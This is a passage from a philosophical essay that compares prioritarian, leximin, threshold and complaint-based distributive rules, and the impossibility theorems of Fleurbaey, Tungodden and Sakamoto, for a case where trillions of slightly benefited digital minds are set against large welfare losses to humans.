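Higher values of γ protect humans better. With γ = 2, a million minds per human can't justify a fall below about 0.1, a billion can justify a fall to about 0.0001, and it takes about 100 billion to justify a fall to one millionth. Any given number of minds can justify a fall only to a certain level, but that level approaches zero as the number of minds grows.

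It is hard to see why the last millionth of a point should matter infinitely more than the 50 points above it. That millionth is much smaller than the 0.1 that each mind gains, which is itself barely noticeable. Anyone who objects to pushing humans to zero would presumably object just as strongly to leaving them a millionth of a point above it.

The penalty also depends on what zero means. Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, explains that Adler sets zero at a life that is exactly as good for the person as not existing. The infinite penalty therefore applies to a life that is neutral for the person living it, even though much worse lives are possible. And because w measures a whole life, a policy could kill most adult humans without triggering the penalty, as long as their lives had been good enough overall up to then.

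### Digital minds get the same protection

The infinite penalty applies to anyone at zero, human or digital. Suppose one digital mind will be at zero unless all 8 billion humans fall from 50 to 10. If γ is at least 1, raising the mind from zero to even one millionth has infinite value, while the human loss is finite. The humans should therefore accept the loss, even if it would leave each of them at one millionth.

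If many digital minds have very short lives, some of them could have wellbeing at or near zero. The infinite penalty could then require humans to give up almost everything for them. A single mind at zero would be enough, whereas under the original policy it took trillions of minds to outweigh the human loss.

An infinite penalty also makes some disasters impossible to compare. The sum is minus infinity whether one human ends up at zero or all 8 billion do, so it gives no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. It also stays at minus infinity if everyone else becomes better off while one individual remains at zero. A prioritarian could add rules for such cases, but would then no longer be relying on the sum alone.

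Uncertainty makes the problem more general. When γ is at least 1, a policy with even a tiny chance of leaving someone at zero has an expected moral value of minus infinity. With billions of humans and trillions of digital minds, probably every available policy carries that chance, so all of them would tie.

Adler and Treich describe a related problem in climate economics. Under the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", a small chance of catastrophe can make the expected loss infinite. The theorem depends on the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A utilitarian can avoid it by using a measure of well-being on which that value stays finite. This may not help a prioritarian who uses an Atkinson function, because the priority weight still becomes infinite as well-being approaches zero, whatever level of well-being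 is set as zero.

### Below zero

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, shows how Atkinson functions fail for lives below zero. The function ln w is undefined for negative well-being. With γ = 3, g is decreasing in that range, so making a miserable person more miserable counts as an improvement. With γ = 2/3, g is increasing but convex there, so it favours transfers from the worse off to the better off among people with negative well-being.

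With γ = 2, the formula −1/w gives −0.02 at 50 and 0.1 at −10, so it would wrongly count a human's fall from 50 to −10 as an improvement of 0.12. That is more than a mind at 100 could add, however happy it became.

One response is to use Atkinson functions only when every life is certain to stay above zero. But Nebel points out that no real policy choice meets this condition, because there is no society in which we can be certain that everyone has a life worth living and would still have one whatever we did. The condition is even less realistic for digital minds, whose lives might be bad on balance.

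Another response is to move zero down to the worst possible life. There may be no such life, since any amount of suffering could presumably be greater. This is easier to see with a digital mind that can run faster or for longer than a human brain. Moving zero down also causes trouble when population size varies. With γ above 1, every positive level has a negative value under g, so for any number of horrible lives, a large enough number of wonderful lives gets a lower total. Adler avoids this by subtracting the value of a neutral life from each person's value, but Nebel notes that the adjusted rule depends on the unit of well-being when populations vary.

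A third possibility, following Adler and Treich, is to set the zero point at the worst life in any available option. Nebel tests this with Ann and Bob, who are equally miserable. We can give each of them 1 point, or give Bob alone 3. If their current level counts as zero, the outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and an Atkinson function with γ = 0.5 ranks helping both higher. Now add an option that makes each of them 100 points worse off. Zero moves down to that level, and the original outcomes become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The same function now ranks helping only Bob higher, even though nobody has any reason to choose the new option.

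Humans could lose their protection in the same way. With γ = 5, moving zero down by 100 points cuts the break-even ratio from 2.5 million to about 3,900. At 10,000 minds per human, someone who wanted the policy to go ahead could therefore reverse the verdict by proposing an atrocious alternative.

No other choice of g can keep all the attractions of the Atkinson family while also covering negative lives. Nebel proves that a prioritarian ranking that covers both positive and negative well-being must sometimes change when we multiply everyone's well-being by the same positive number. In terms of g, the proof is short:

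1. Adding a constant to g changes no ranking when the population is fixed, so we can set g(0) = 0.
2. Because g is continuous and has no lower bound, there is some loss x for which g(1) + g(−x) = 0. One person's rise from 0 to 1 then exactly balances another's fall from 0 to −x.
3. If doubling all levels never changed a ranking, g(2) + g(−2x) would also have to be 0.
4. But strict concavity makes g(2) less than 2g(1), and g(−2x) less than 2g(−x). Their sum is therefore less than 2 × [g(1) + g(−x)], which is 0.

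So a prioritarian who wants to rank lives on both sides of zero has to let the choice of g depend on the unit of well-being, as Kolm–Pollak functions do. Nebel thinks this is acceptable and argues that a ranking should apply to amounts of well-being, such as 2 units of a specified size, rather than to bare numbers.

A priority function that covers negative lives also cannot have an infinite penalty at zero. Because g is strictly increasing, a life at −1 must have a lower value than a life at 0, and nothing is lower than minus infinity. An infinite penalty is possible only at the bottom of the scale. If lives can always get worse, the scale has no bottom, and enough small gains can outweigh a fall to any level. With the Kolm–Pollak function for β = 0.1, for instance, outweighing a fall from 50 to 0 takes about 2.2 million minds per human, and outweighing a fall from 50 to −100 takes about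 49 billion.

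## Leximin, where priority becomes absolute

Leximin can protect humans at every level of well-being, including levels below zero, because it never adds up gains across individuals. As Sen (1979) describes it in *Equality of What?*, we first compare the worst off in each outcome and move up to the next position only if they are equally well off. Two outcomes are equally good only if they match at every position.

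In the original example, the worst off are humans in both outcomes, at 50 without the policy and at 10 with it. Leximin therefore rejects the policy at the first step, however many digital minds would benefit. It would still do so if each mind's welfare rose to a million, or if the humans' welfare fell only to 49.999.

Leximin's later steps matter when the policy doesn't affect the worst-off individual. Suppose one human is at 5 whether or not the policy goes ahead. Maximin, a simpler rule that compares only the worst off, then counts the two outcomes as equally good, even though all the other humans would fall from 50 to 10. Leximin goes on to compare the second-worst-off position, which is at 50 without the policy and 10 with it, so it still rejects the policy.

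Leximin uses only information about who is better off than whom. Adding 100 to every level or doubling every level does not change how it ranks outcomes, so it does not depend on the choice of zero point, as Atkinson functions do, or on the choice of unit, as Kolm–Pollak functions do. It also requires less information about how humans compare with digital minds. We would have to know that a human at 10 is worse off than a mind at 100, but not by how much.

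### Why no γ is high enough

Atkinson functions approach leximin as γ grows, but only in the sense that they come to agree with it about any two given outcomes. With γ above 1, an Atkinson prioritarian rejects the policy when

H × [10^(1−γ) − 50^(1−γ)] > N × [100^(1−γ) − 100.1^(1−γ)].

Dividing both sides by 10^(1−γ) gives

H × [1 − 5^(1−γ)] > N × [10^(1−γ) − 10.01^(1−γ)].

As γ grows, the left side approaches H and the right side approaches zero. So whatever N is, a high enough γ makes the left side larger. The same thing happens with any two outcomes that leximin ranks unequally, because the lowest level at which they differ eventually dominates both sums. *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* credits Hammond, Meyer and Lambert with the formal result that connects leximin to extreme inequality aversion. (Other rankings can also count as extremely averse to inequality. Bosmans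 (2005), in *Comparing Degrees of Inequality Aversion*, tests three criteria, and on two of them leximin is a special case within a larger set.)

If γ is fixed and N grows, the left side stays the same while the right side grows without limit, so the policy eventually counts as better. For any given number of minds, some γ protects the humans, but no single γ protects them against every number. A prioritarian who chose γ = 11 because a trillion minds per human seemed like a safe maximum would have to choose again if the maximum turned out to be higher.

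The two views also disagree when the population is tiny. Take one human at 50 and one digital mind that would rise from 100 to 100.1. With γ = 5, the mind's gain outweighs any human loss smaller than about 0.003, whereas leximin rejects every loss. And a γ that agrees with leximin about one policy can disagree about another. If humans fell only from 50 to 49 while a million minds per human rose from 100 to 200, a prioritarian would need a γ of about 22 to reject the policy, compared with 4.55 for the fall to 10. (These figures, and the others for the example below, are calculated from the formulas.)

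### One digital mind at the bottom

Suppose one digital mind is at 5 and the policy would raise it to 5.1. All 8 billion humans would still fall from 50 to 10. That mind is now the worst-off individual with or without the policy, and the policy makes it better off, so leximin accepts the policy.

Leximin would accept the policy even if the humans fell much further, to 5.01. As long as they all stay above 5, the worst-off individual is better off with the policy than without it. The mind's gain could also be much smaller than 0.1, since under leximin even a billionth of a point is enough to justify the humans' fall to 10.

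Under Atkinson prioritarianism, γ would have to be about 35 for one mind's rise from 5 to 5.1 to outweigh the loss to all 8 billion humans. So raising γ to protect humans from being outweighed by trillions of happy minds also makes it easier for a single unhappy mind to outweigh all humans.

Sen notes that leximin gives priority to positions, such as "worst off" and "second worst off", and that it gives particular people priority over others only when everyone holds the same position in both outcomes. Humans hold the lowest positions in the original example, but the rule doesn't guarantee that they always will.

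Numbers can therefore still matter indirectly. If each of 8 trillion digital minds had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being worse off than every human, we should expect about eight such minds. Under leximin, a larger digital population doesn't add weight to anyone's claim, but it raises the chance that some digital mind will be the worst off. We would then have to judge policies that affect that mind by what they do for it before considering humans.

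### The objection from absolute priority

Sen criticises leximin for ignoring questions of "how much" and "how many". Leximin ranks (3, 2) above (4, 1), where choosing the more equal outcome means the first person loses one point and the second gains one. It also ranks (3, 2) above (10, 1), where the first person loses seven points and the second still gains only one. The ranking is also the same whether the interests of the worst off conflict with those of one other person or a billion.

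Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, imagines one person in quite serious pain, at a welfare level of 8.9, and 1,000 others in almost equally serious pain, at 9.1. We can either give the first person a chocolate, raising them to 9, or relieve the pain of the 1,000, raising them all to 100. Absolute priority favours the chocolate. Crisp finds this "almost as absurd as leveling down", which means making the better off worse off for the sake of equality when nobody benefits. Leximin would still favour the chocolate if the person at 8.9 were a digital mind and all 8 billion humans took the place of the 1,000 others.

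Adler grants that prioritarianism has a drawback in letting large numbers of people outweigh the worse off, but finds absolute priority even more counterintuitive. The reasons come from a theory of claims, which Voorhoeve summarises. A person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and the claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. The fairer outcome is the one supported by the greater total strength of claims. On this theory, someone slightly worse off has only a weak claim to a chocolate, and leximin is wrong to let that claim defeat a strong one.

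This argument is most convincing when only two individuals are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pill that can either keep one patient's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure others, who are slightly better off, of a serious chronic condition. Giving the pill to the patient with headaches seems wrong even if it would cure only one other patient, so the argument doesn't depend on adding up claims. In the original example, however, each human has a far stronger claim than any digital mind, and the minds can win only because Adler's theory adds up their claims. A defender of leximin can accept that the size of a claim matters and still reject adding claims up.

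### What defenders can say

Adler's theory draws on Nagel, who reached a different conclusion about numbers. In *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, Adler (2013) quotes Nagel's description of an "egalitarian priority system" that meets the most urgent needs first, "regardless of numbers". Nagel would have us compare people in pairs and choose the outcome that is least unacceptable to whoever objects to it most. In the original example, the human can object to falling from 50 to 10, while each digital mind can object only to missing a gain of 0.1 when it is already at 100. No digital mind has an objection as serious as the human's, and no single being would experience all the minds' gains together.

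This is a good argument against the policy, but whether it supports leximin depends on what makes an objection serious. If only a person's level matters, the mind at 5 has a more serious objection than any human, and the humans must fall to 10 for its sake. If the size of the gain or loss matters too, a human who would lose 40 points can plausibly object more strongly than a mind that would miss a gain of 0.1. Pairwise comparison would then protect the humans in both cases, whereas leximin protects them only in the first.

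According to Crisp, Nagel allowed that a larger benefit to someone better off might be more urgent than a smaller benefit to the worst off. Nagel also thought that numbers count, and admitted that the test of acceptability couldn't explain why. Crisp replies that allowing larger benefits to be more urgent amounts to giving up the test. That doesn't seem to follow, since we can measure how unacceptable an outcome is to someone by both how badly off they would be and how much they would lose. But the resulting view would no longer be leximin.

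A more formal defence of leximin against the objection about numbers is that a compromise is hard to sustain. The compromise would apply leximin when only two people's interests conflict, and let numbers count otherwise. Sen reports that, given two standard conditions, this limited version entails leximin in full. So someone who would never trade a worse-off human's loss for one better-off mind's gain can't easily say that gains to a billion such minds would be enough. This defence has no force against prioritarians, who already accept some one-to-one trades.

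Tännsjö's *Setting Health-Care Priorities. What Ethical Theories Tell Us. A Response* counts the maximin/leximin theory among the most plausible theories of how to distribute scarce resources, along with utilitarianism and egalitarianism. Some defenders of leximin appeal to the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one individual doesn't compensate another for a loss. But a human who falls from 50 to 10 gets no compensation from a digital mind's rise from 5 to 5.1 either. If lack of compensation makes the original policy wrong, it also counts against leximin's verdict here.

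One could also apply the rule to something other than well-being. Sen points out that John Rawls, the philosopher most often associated with maximin, applied it to "primary goods" such as income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect, and gave basic liberties priority over economic gains. A digital mind at 5 that already had its fair share of these goods would then have no special claim on the humans. But this change could also weaken the protection for humans. Sen objects that Rawls's principle gives disabled people nothing extra for being disabled, however much harder it is for them to turn income into well-being. Humans might be in that position relative to digital minds. If everyone got the same income, and it was enough for a digital mind but too little to feed a human, there would be no income inequality for Rawls's principle to correct.

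### Absolute priority below a threshold

Leximin violates continuity, but a rule can violate continuity without giving anyone absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a discontinuous rule that ranks outcomes by the sum of one priority function and uses a second priority function only to break exact ties. Enough small gains can still outweigh a large loss under this rule, because they can raise the first sum by more than the loss lowers it. To protect humans however many digital minds there are, a discontinuous rule must give preventing human losses absolute priority over the minds' gains.

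Threshold rules do this for some losses. Crisp defends a version based on the compassion an impartial spectator would feel for the badly off. In the encyclopedia's formalisation, we first compare the sums of g, counting everyone above the threshold as if they were exactly at it. We consider well-being above the threshold only if those sums tie, and Crisp's rule then adds it up as utilitarianism does. Campbell Brown's rule, prioritarianism with a lexical threshold, is the same except that it applies a priority function above the threshold too.

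Each rule accepts a given human loss when the number of digital minds per human exceeds the value shown. The values assume a threshold of 30 and minds whose welfare rises from 100 to 100.1. Brown's rule uses γ = 2.

| Humans fall from 50 to | Crisp's rule | Brown's rule | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 500 | No number |
| 30 | 200 | 1,335 | No number |
| 29 | No number | No number | No number |
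| 10 | No number | No number | No number |

Both rules protect humans from the fall to 10, and unlike an infinite penalty at zero, they do so well before life stops being worth living. But they leave humans exposed to the first 20 points of the fall. Crisp's rule protects humans from that part of the fall less than ordinary prioritarianism would, because it gives no extra weight to the worse off above the threshold.

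They also do better than leximin in some versions of the case with one digital mind at 5. If that mind rises to 5.1 and the humans fall to 10, everyone affected ends up below the threshold, and losses and gains below it are added in the usual way. With γ = 2, it would take about 17 such minds per human, or 136 billion in all, to justify the humans' loss. But if the humans fall only to 30, their entire loss is above the threshold, and the gain to a single mind outweighs the losses of all 8 billion humans.

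The objection to absolute priority applies again at the threshold. A human at 29 can't lose even a thousandth of a point for the sake of minds at 31, no matter how many there are or how much each would gain. Under Crisp's rule, 200 minds per human are enough to justify a fall to 30, but no number could justify a fall to 29.999. Someone who thinks basic needs are met at exactly 30 might accept this, but it is hard to believe that any need has such a precise cutoff.

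The threshold must also be in the right place relative to the digital minds. In the original example, humans are safe at every N only if the threshold is above 10 and no higher than 100. If it were 150, perhaps because lives much better than any human's had changed people's idea of what is enough, the minds would be below it too. Their gains would then count in the same sum as the humans' losses, and with γ = 2, slightly more than 8,010 minds per human would again outweigh the fall to 10.

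## Why limited priority and limited aggregation conflict

Threshold rules protect humans from the fall to 10 no matter how many digital minds there are, but they do so by making priority absolute at the threshold. A more moderate rule would stop trivial gains from together outweighing a severe loss, but still let large gains to many individuals outweigh a trivial loss to the worst off. It wouldn't have to be a sum or take any other particular form.

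Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show how little room there is for such a rule. They use "the tyranny of aggregation" for swamping, where a tiny gain to enough well-off people justifies a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. If we rule this out and accept replication invariance, we have to give the worst off full priority, even when a tiny gain to them requires large losses for any number of well-off people. They call this the tyranny of non-aggregation.

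### Five modest conditions

Fleurbaey and colleagues, a team made up of Fleurbaey, Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, prove a version of the result from five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Applied to humans and digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal non-aggregative priority | For any gain to a worst-off individual, some loss is so small that the gain outweighs it even if all the best off suffer it, however many they are | Raising one human from 10 to 50 outweighs some small loss to every digital mind at 100, whether there are a thousand minds or a trillion |
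| Minimal aggregation | Large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one individual | Enormous gains to all the minds and all other humans outweigh a negligible loss to one human |
| Replication invariance | Copying every individual the same number of times leaves the ranking unchanged | One human and 1,000 minds get the same verdict as 8 billion humans and 8 trillion minds |
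| Acyclicity | "Better than" never runs in a circle | A series of improvements can't lead back to where it began |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone is better off in one outcome, that outcome is better | A policy that harms every human and every mind makes things worse |

The priority condition applies only if the best off remain best off and the gainer doesn't join them. Suppose three people have welfare levels of 1, 9 and 9. Raising the first to 3 may or may not justify lowering the others to 8, because the condition leaves open how small the loss must be. But if a loss of 1 is small enough with two people at 9, it must also be small enough with two trillion. A large gain to one of the best off can still outweigh a small gain to the worst off, so the condition is much weaker than leximin. The condition applies an idea from T. M. Scanlon, who thinks we should spare one person an hour of extremely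 painful electric shocks even if doing so makes millions of people miss fifteen minutes of a World Cup match.

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism violate only minimal non-aggregative priority, because on both views enough losses to digital minds outweigh any finite gain to a human, however small each loss is. Leximin violates only minimal aggregation, because it rules out even the smallest loss to the worst off. No ranking satisfies all five conditions, even if it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

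### A contradiction with 500 people

To illustrate the proof, Fleurbaey and colleagues imagine 100 people who are very badly off and 400 who are very well off. They assume that a gain of 2 or more to a worst-off person below 10 outweighs a loss of 1 to each of the best off, as long as the best off stay above 80. They then consider a sequence of 101 outcomes.

| Outcome | The 100 badly off | The 400 well off |
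|---|---|---|
| Z0 | all at 0 | all at 200 |
| Z1 | one at 3, 99 at 0 | all at 199 |
| Z2 | two at 3, 98 at 0 | all at 198 |
| … | … | … |
| Z99 | 99 at 3, one at 0 | all at 101 |
| Z100 | all at 3 | all at 100 |

At each step, one more person rises from 0 to 3 and each of the 400 loses 1. By the priority condition, Z1 is better than Z0, Z2 is better than Z1, and so on up to Z100. By acyclicity, Z0 can't be better than Z100.

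Next, take just five people. In outcome X, one person has a welfare level of 3 and the other four are at 100. In outcome Y, that person is at 0 and the other four are at 200. Assume that in any population of at least five, gains of 50 or more to everyone else outweigh a loss of less than 5 to one person. Then Y is better than X.

Finally, suppose we replace each person in both outcomes with 100 people at the same level. X becomes 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100, which is Z100. Y becomes 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200, which is Z0. By replication invariance, Z0 is better than Z100, which acyclicity has already ruled out.

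The proof works for any other numbers. Each step looks reasonable by itself, since someone at the bottom gains 3 points and nobody loses more than 1. But each badly off person gains only once, while the same 400 people lose every time, so by the end each of the 400 has lost 100 points.

The same reasoning applies to the original policy. Suppose raising digital minds by 0.1 each can never justify one human's fall from 50 to 10, however many minds there are and however well off they already are. Suppose also that there are 1,000 humans at 50 and any number of minds at 100. We lower the humans to 10 one at a time, raising every mind by 0.1 each time. Every step makes things worse, so the final outcome, with the humans at 10 and the minds at 200, can't be better than the first. By replication invariance, the same is true of one human and a thousandth as many minds. Raising any number of minds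 from 100 to 200 therefore can't justify one human's fall to 10. If we start with a million humans instead, even raising the minds from 100 to 100,100 can't justify it. In Nojoumian's terms, rejecting Numbers Win means we must also reject Large Benefits Win.

This argument works only if populations can be any finite size. If there could never be more than a trillion minds per human, a prioritarian with γ = 11 could reject the original policy in every possible case. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that distributions are test cases for a moral theory, which must therefore handle every logically possible one. Someone interested only in practice may not accept that. But a milder form of the dilemma remains when numbers are limited, because weights steep enough to keep a trillion minds from outweighing a human give that human nearly absolute priority over a single mind. With γ = 11, a loss of about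 a ten-billionth of a point to a human at 10 outweighs any gain, however large, to one mind at 100.

### Protecting the worst off only as a group

A rule can reject the original policy at every N and satisfy replication invariance without giving the worst off absolute priority. Suppose we score each outcome as half the worst-off individual's well-being plus half the average well-being. The policy lowers the first part of the score by 20 and raises the second by less than 0.05, since nobody gains more than 0.1, so the rule rejects it however many minds there are. If each mind gained 100 points instead, two minds per human would be enough to make the policy better.

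The rule violates minimal non-aggregative priority because it doesn't protect humans one by one. For example, it ranks Z1 below Z0. One person rises to 3, but the lowest level stays the same because 99 others are still at 0, and the average falls. Humans also lose their protection in the original example if a single individual, human or digital, is at 5 with or without the policy. The lowest level is then 5 either way, so only the average matters, and the break-even ratio is 400, as it is under utilitarianism.

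Asheim and Zuber consider continuous rules that can weight individuals by their rank. They prove that any such rule that satisfies replication invariance and a few standard conditions either gives all the weight to the worst-off individual or violates the priority condition. The half-and-half rule violates the condition. It would still do so if we required priority only when at least a thousand of the worst off gain together because, as Fleurbaey and colleagues point out, replication invariance makes priority for a large number of gainers equivalent to priority for one. The rule would pass only if the condition were limited to cases where all of the worst off gain.

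### Weakening the conditions

The conditions may still seem too strong in special cases. The priority condition applies even when the worst-off person is extremely rich, or when the gain lifts that person well above the average. Minimal aggregation applies even when there are only two people, and one might then side with the worse off. Fleurbaey and colleagues therefore restrict priority to cases where the gainer stays below the average and below some low level of well-being, while the best off stay above some high level. They restrict aggregation to populations above a certain size. The contradiction remains, and deriving it no longer requires weak Pareto. So protecting only desperately poor humans, and only against extremely well-off minds, doesn't avoid the conflict.

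It also seems reasonable to give priority only to gains above a minimum size, so that we don't have to hold back trillions of minds for a trivial benefit. The contradiction then returns if we add the Pigou–Dalton principle. In a similar proof, Sakamoto uses this principle to divide one large gain among many people. Suppose there are 1,000 humans at 10, and raising one of them to 50 outweighs a loss of 0.1 to every mind. By Pigou–Dalton, sharing the 40 points equally would be even better, and each human would gain 0.04. By replication invariance, one human's gain of 0.04 must then outweigh a loss of 0.1 to each of any number of minds.

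The conflict can be avoided by giving up Pigou–Dalton. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that counts how many individuals are below each of a series of evenly spaced thresholds, starting with the lowest. But few people who care about the worse off would accept how this rule ranks some transfers. If the lowest threshold is at 10, the rule counts it as worse when someone at 11 gives 2 points to someone at 5, because both are then below 10.

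The contradiction disappears if the aggregation condition is restricted further, so that it applies only when those who gain remain below a certain level. Brown's threshold rule, with the threshold as a poverty line, then satisfies all the conditions. The rule lets gains add up among the poor, but still gives any loss below the line absolute priority over gains above it.

Alternatively, the aggregation condition could apply only when the person who loses is above the poverty line. Leximin could then apply below the line and prioritarianism above it. With a line at 30, this would protect humans from the fall to 10, but a fall from 50 to 40 would still be justified if enough minds gained.

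### Complaints that go in a circle

Nagel's pairwise comparison looked promising because it could protect humans both from the original policy and from the claims of a single mind at 5. Fleurbaey and colleagues formalise this idea, which Scanlon shares, as the *complaint model*. An individual's complaint against an outcome is how much less priority-weighted well-being they have in it than in the alternative. The better outcome is the one whose largest complaint is smaller. If the largest complaints are equal, we compare the second largest, and so on. The number of complaints therefore matters only when there are ties.

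This model satisfies every condition except acyclicity. Suppose that g(w) = √w, and that there are ten humans at 50 and any number of minds at 100. Each of ten policies lowers a different human to 10 and raises every mind by 10. A human who falls to 10 has a complaint of √50 − √10, or about 3.91. A mind that misses one rise has a complaint of at most √110 − √100, or about 0.49. Each policy therefore makes things worse, whichever others we have already adopted. But all ten together raise the minds from 100 to 200, and a mind that misses this has a complaint of about 4.14, which is larger than any human's. The ten policies together are therefore an improvement, even though adopting them one at a time makes things worse at every step.

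Fleurbaey and colleagues find a cycle with only three people. With the same g, the outcome (1, 1, 15) is better than (1, 0, 17), which is better than (0, 0, 25), which is better than (1, 1, 15).

Deciding only which options are permissible, without ranking them, might make circles matter less, but the contradiction remains if at least one option must always be permissible. Each condition would then prohibit an option whenever an available alternative improved on it in the way the condition describes. When all the outcomes from Z0 to Z100 are available, the priority condition prohibits each outcome from Z0 to Z99 because the next one is available. The aggregation condition and replication invariance together prohibit Z100 because Z0 is available, so no option is permissible. Limiting priority to gains above a minimum size doesn't help here either, given a matching version of Pigou–Dalton.

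Fleurbaey and colleagues find a way to avoid the conflict if the priority condition applies only to choices between two options. In their revised complaint model, individuals compare each option with the best they could get from any available option. Suppose we can lower any number of the ten humans, from none to all. If we lower none, each mind has a complaint of 4.14, because it could have been at 200. If we lower one, each mind's complaint is about 3.65 and that human's is 3.91. Lowering more humans only adds further complaints of 3.91. The model therefore requires us to sacrifice exactly one human. But if we can only sacrifice one human or none, we must sacrifice none, because each mind then misses at most a rise from 100 to 110.

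This violates a consistency condition called Alpha, under which a permissible option must remain permissible when we remove some of the others. Adding Alpha brings the contradiction back. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree about Alpha, with two of them accepting it and the third noting that several standard theories violate it. For example, if a theory permits any option of at least average value, removing bad options raises the average and can make a previously permissible option impermissible.

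Moral theories may not all have to satisfy Alpha, but humans would have good reason to want it here. Under the revised model, someone who wanted to sacrifice one human could make doing so permissible by adding an option to sacrifice ten. Nebel's example of the moving zero point has the same weakness.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Giving up replication invariance makes limited priority compatible with minimal aggregation, but only because minimal aggregation is weak. Sakamoto considers a stronger condition called *quantitative aggregation*. It requires that some fixed number of individuals, each gaining at least a certain amount, can outweigh a certain smaller loss to one individual, however large the rest of the population is.

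Suppose that gains of 10 to each of 1,000 minds outweigh a loss of 1 to one human. Suppose also that one human's rise from 10 to 50 outweighs a loss of 0.1 to each of any number of minds. Both claims sound moderate, but they conflict even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton. With these numbers, Sakamoto's proof goes as follows:

1. Start with 101 humans at 10 and 4,141,000 minds at 200.
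2. Raise the humans to 50 one at a time, lowering every mind by 0.1 each time. By the priority condition, no step makes things worse. The minds end up at 189.9.
3. Lower one human by 1 and raise 1,000 minds by 10. By quantitative aggregation, this doesn't make things worse. Do it 41 times for each human, choosing 1,000 new minds each time. After 4,141 rounds, every mind has gained once.
4. The humans are now at 9 and the minds at 199.9. Everyone is worse off than at the start, although no step made things worse.

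Weak Pareto implies that the final outcome is worse than the first, which contradicts the steps that led to it. So someone who wants each human to have this kind of protection can't also hold that any fixed number of minds, such as a thousand, is always enough to outweigh a small human loss.

*Ratio aggregation* replaces the fixed number with a fixed share of the population, say a tenth. In the third step, each round would have to benefit about 414,000 minds instead of 1,000. Over the 4,141 rounds, each mind would gain about 4,100 points on average, far more than the 10.1 it lost earlier, so the proof no longer works. Sakamoto shows that ratio aggregation can be combined with a narrower priority condition, which applies only when the gainer is below a poverty threshold and the losers are above a higher one. Sakamoto proves this with a rule whose priority function changes with the size of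 the population.

Ratio aggregation also leads to a contradiction if we restore replication invariance. Sakamoto's proof assumes either Pigou–Dalton or a small enough required share, but the conditions as stated need neither, because the same minds can gain repeatedly. Take one human at 10 and 999 minds at 1,000, and copy them all 4,101 times. Raising the humans to 50 one at a time lowers every mind by a total of 410.1. By replication invariance, the same exchange can't make the outcome worse in the original population. Now lower the original human by 1 and raise all 999 minds by 10, and do this 41 times. The human ends up at 9 and the minds at 999.9, so everyone is worse off again.

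### How a ban on trivial gains becomes leximin

The narrower, two-threshold priority condition protects only individuals who are badly off in absolute terms. Some people might also want to protect a human at 90 from minds at 100. Sakamoto calls the corresponding condition *strong non-aggregation*. It requires that for every gain there is some smaller loss such that giving one individual the gain doesn't make things worse, even if any number of others suffer the loss, provided they all remain better off than the gainer.

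Sakamoto combines this with replication invariance and two welfarist requirements, anonymity (it makes no difference who is at which level) and strong Pareto (an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses). Leximin is the only ranking of equal-sized populations that satisfies all four conditions.

For example, leximin favours raising one human from 10 to 11 even if any number of minds fall from 1,000 to 20. To derive this from the four conditions, we first raise the human to 10.1 and the minds to 1,000.1, which is better for everyone. We then make many copies of this population and raise the humans one at a time to 10.6, lowering all the minds slightly each time. However small each reduction has to be, enough copies will bring the minds down to 10.9. By replication invariance, one human at 10.6 with the minds at 10.9 is at least as good as one human at 10.1 with the minds at 1,000.1.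 Everyone is better off still with the human at 11 and the minds at 20.

Sen's argument for leximin started from absolute priority for the worse off in conflicts between two people. Sakamoto's starts from a condition that seems much less extreme, since it only stops trivial losses from adding up. Because of anonymity, a digital mind that is worst off gets the same absolute priority as a human would. Limiting Sakamoto's condition to cases where the gainers are poor and the losers are rich also allows threshold rules.

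### Should copying everyone matter?

Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance highly plausible, and their illustration supports this view. In both the choice between X and Y and the choice between Z100 and Z0, four people gain 100 points for every person who loses 3. If that is an improvement with five people, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be one with 500. The priority condition looks easier to doubt, because it treats a loss of 1 as trivial even when the same people suffer it a hundred times.

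The ease of copying digital minds matters more for the priority condition than for replication invariance. Replication invariance applies only when the numbers of humans and digital minds grow in the same proportion, so it doesn't apply if a company runs a thousand more copies of each of its digital minds while the number of humans stays the same. The priority condition has to hold however many of the best off there are, including numbers that human populations will probably never reach but digital minds might.

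Giving up replication invariance seems especially odd for a population made up entirely of digital minds, because it could be replicated exactly. Suppose a server runs two minds, which could have welfare levels of 5 each or of 3 and 10. Under the geometric Gini rule, which gives each position twice the weight of the next better-off one, 3 and 10 is better, with a score of 16 against 15. If someone starts an identical server and we must choose the same option for both, 5 each is better, with a score of 75 against 66. Anyone who can pay for a second server can therefore reverse the ranking, even though neither server affects the other and the original minds stand to gain and lose exactly what they did before.

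Fleurbaey and colleagues allow that it might make sense to be more averse to inequality in a larger population, because the same degree of inequality puts more people at a disadvantage. But the larger population also has proportionally more people who benefit from the inequality.

They also report that Fleurbaey and Tungodden derived a contradiction from a different condition, *reinforcement*, together with a slightly different version of minimal aggregation. Suppose rejecting a policy is better than adopting it, and we remove from both outcomes a digital mind that would have gained from the policy. Reinforcement requires that rejecting the policy is still better. A rule that keeps the other conditions must sometimes violate reinforcement, even though it is hard to see how removing someone who stood to gain could strengthen the case for the policy. Giving up replication invariance is therefore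 not enough to escape this form of the dilemma.

Asheim and Zuber are nevertheless willing to relax replication invariance, and they accept that individuals who are equally well off either way can then affect which option is better. To judge a policy, we would have to know how many such individuals there are and how well their lives go, including those who are already dead or will live in the far future. Whether 8 billion humans should fall from 50 to 10 could depend on how many digital minds were deleted centuries ago or will run on computers that nobody has built yet.

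## Rules whose weights depend on the size of the population

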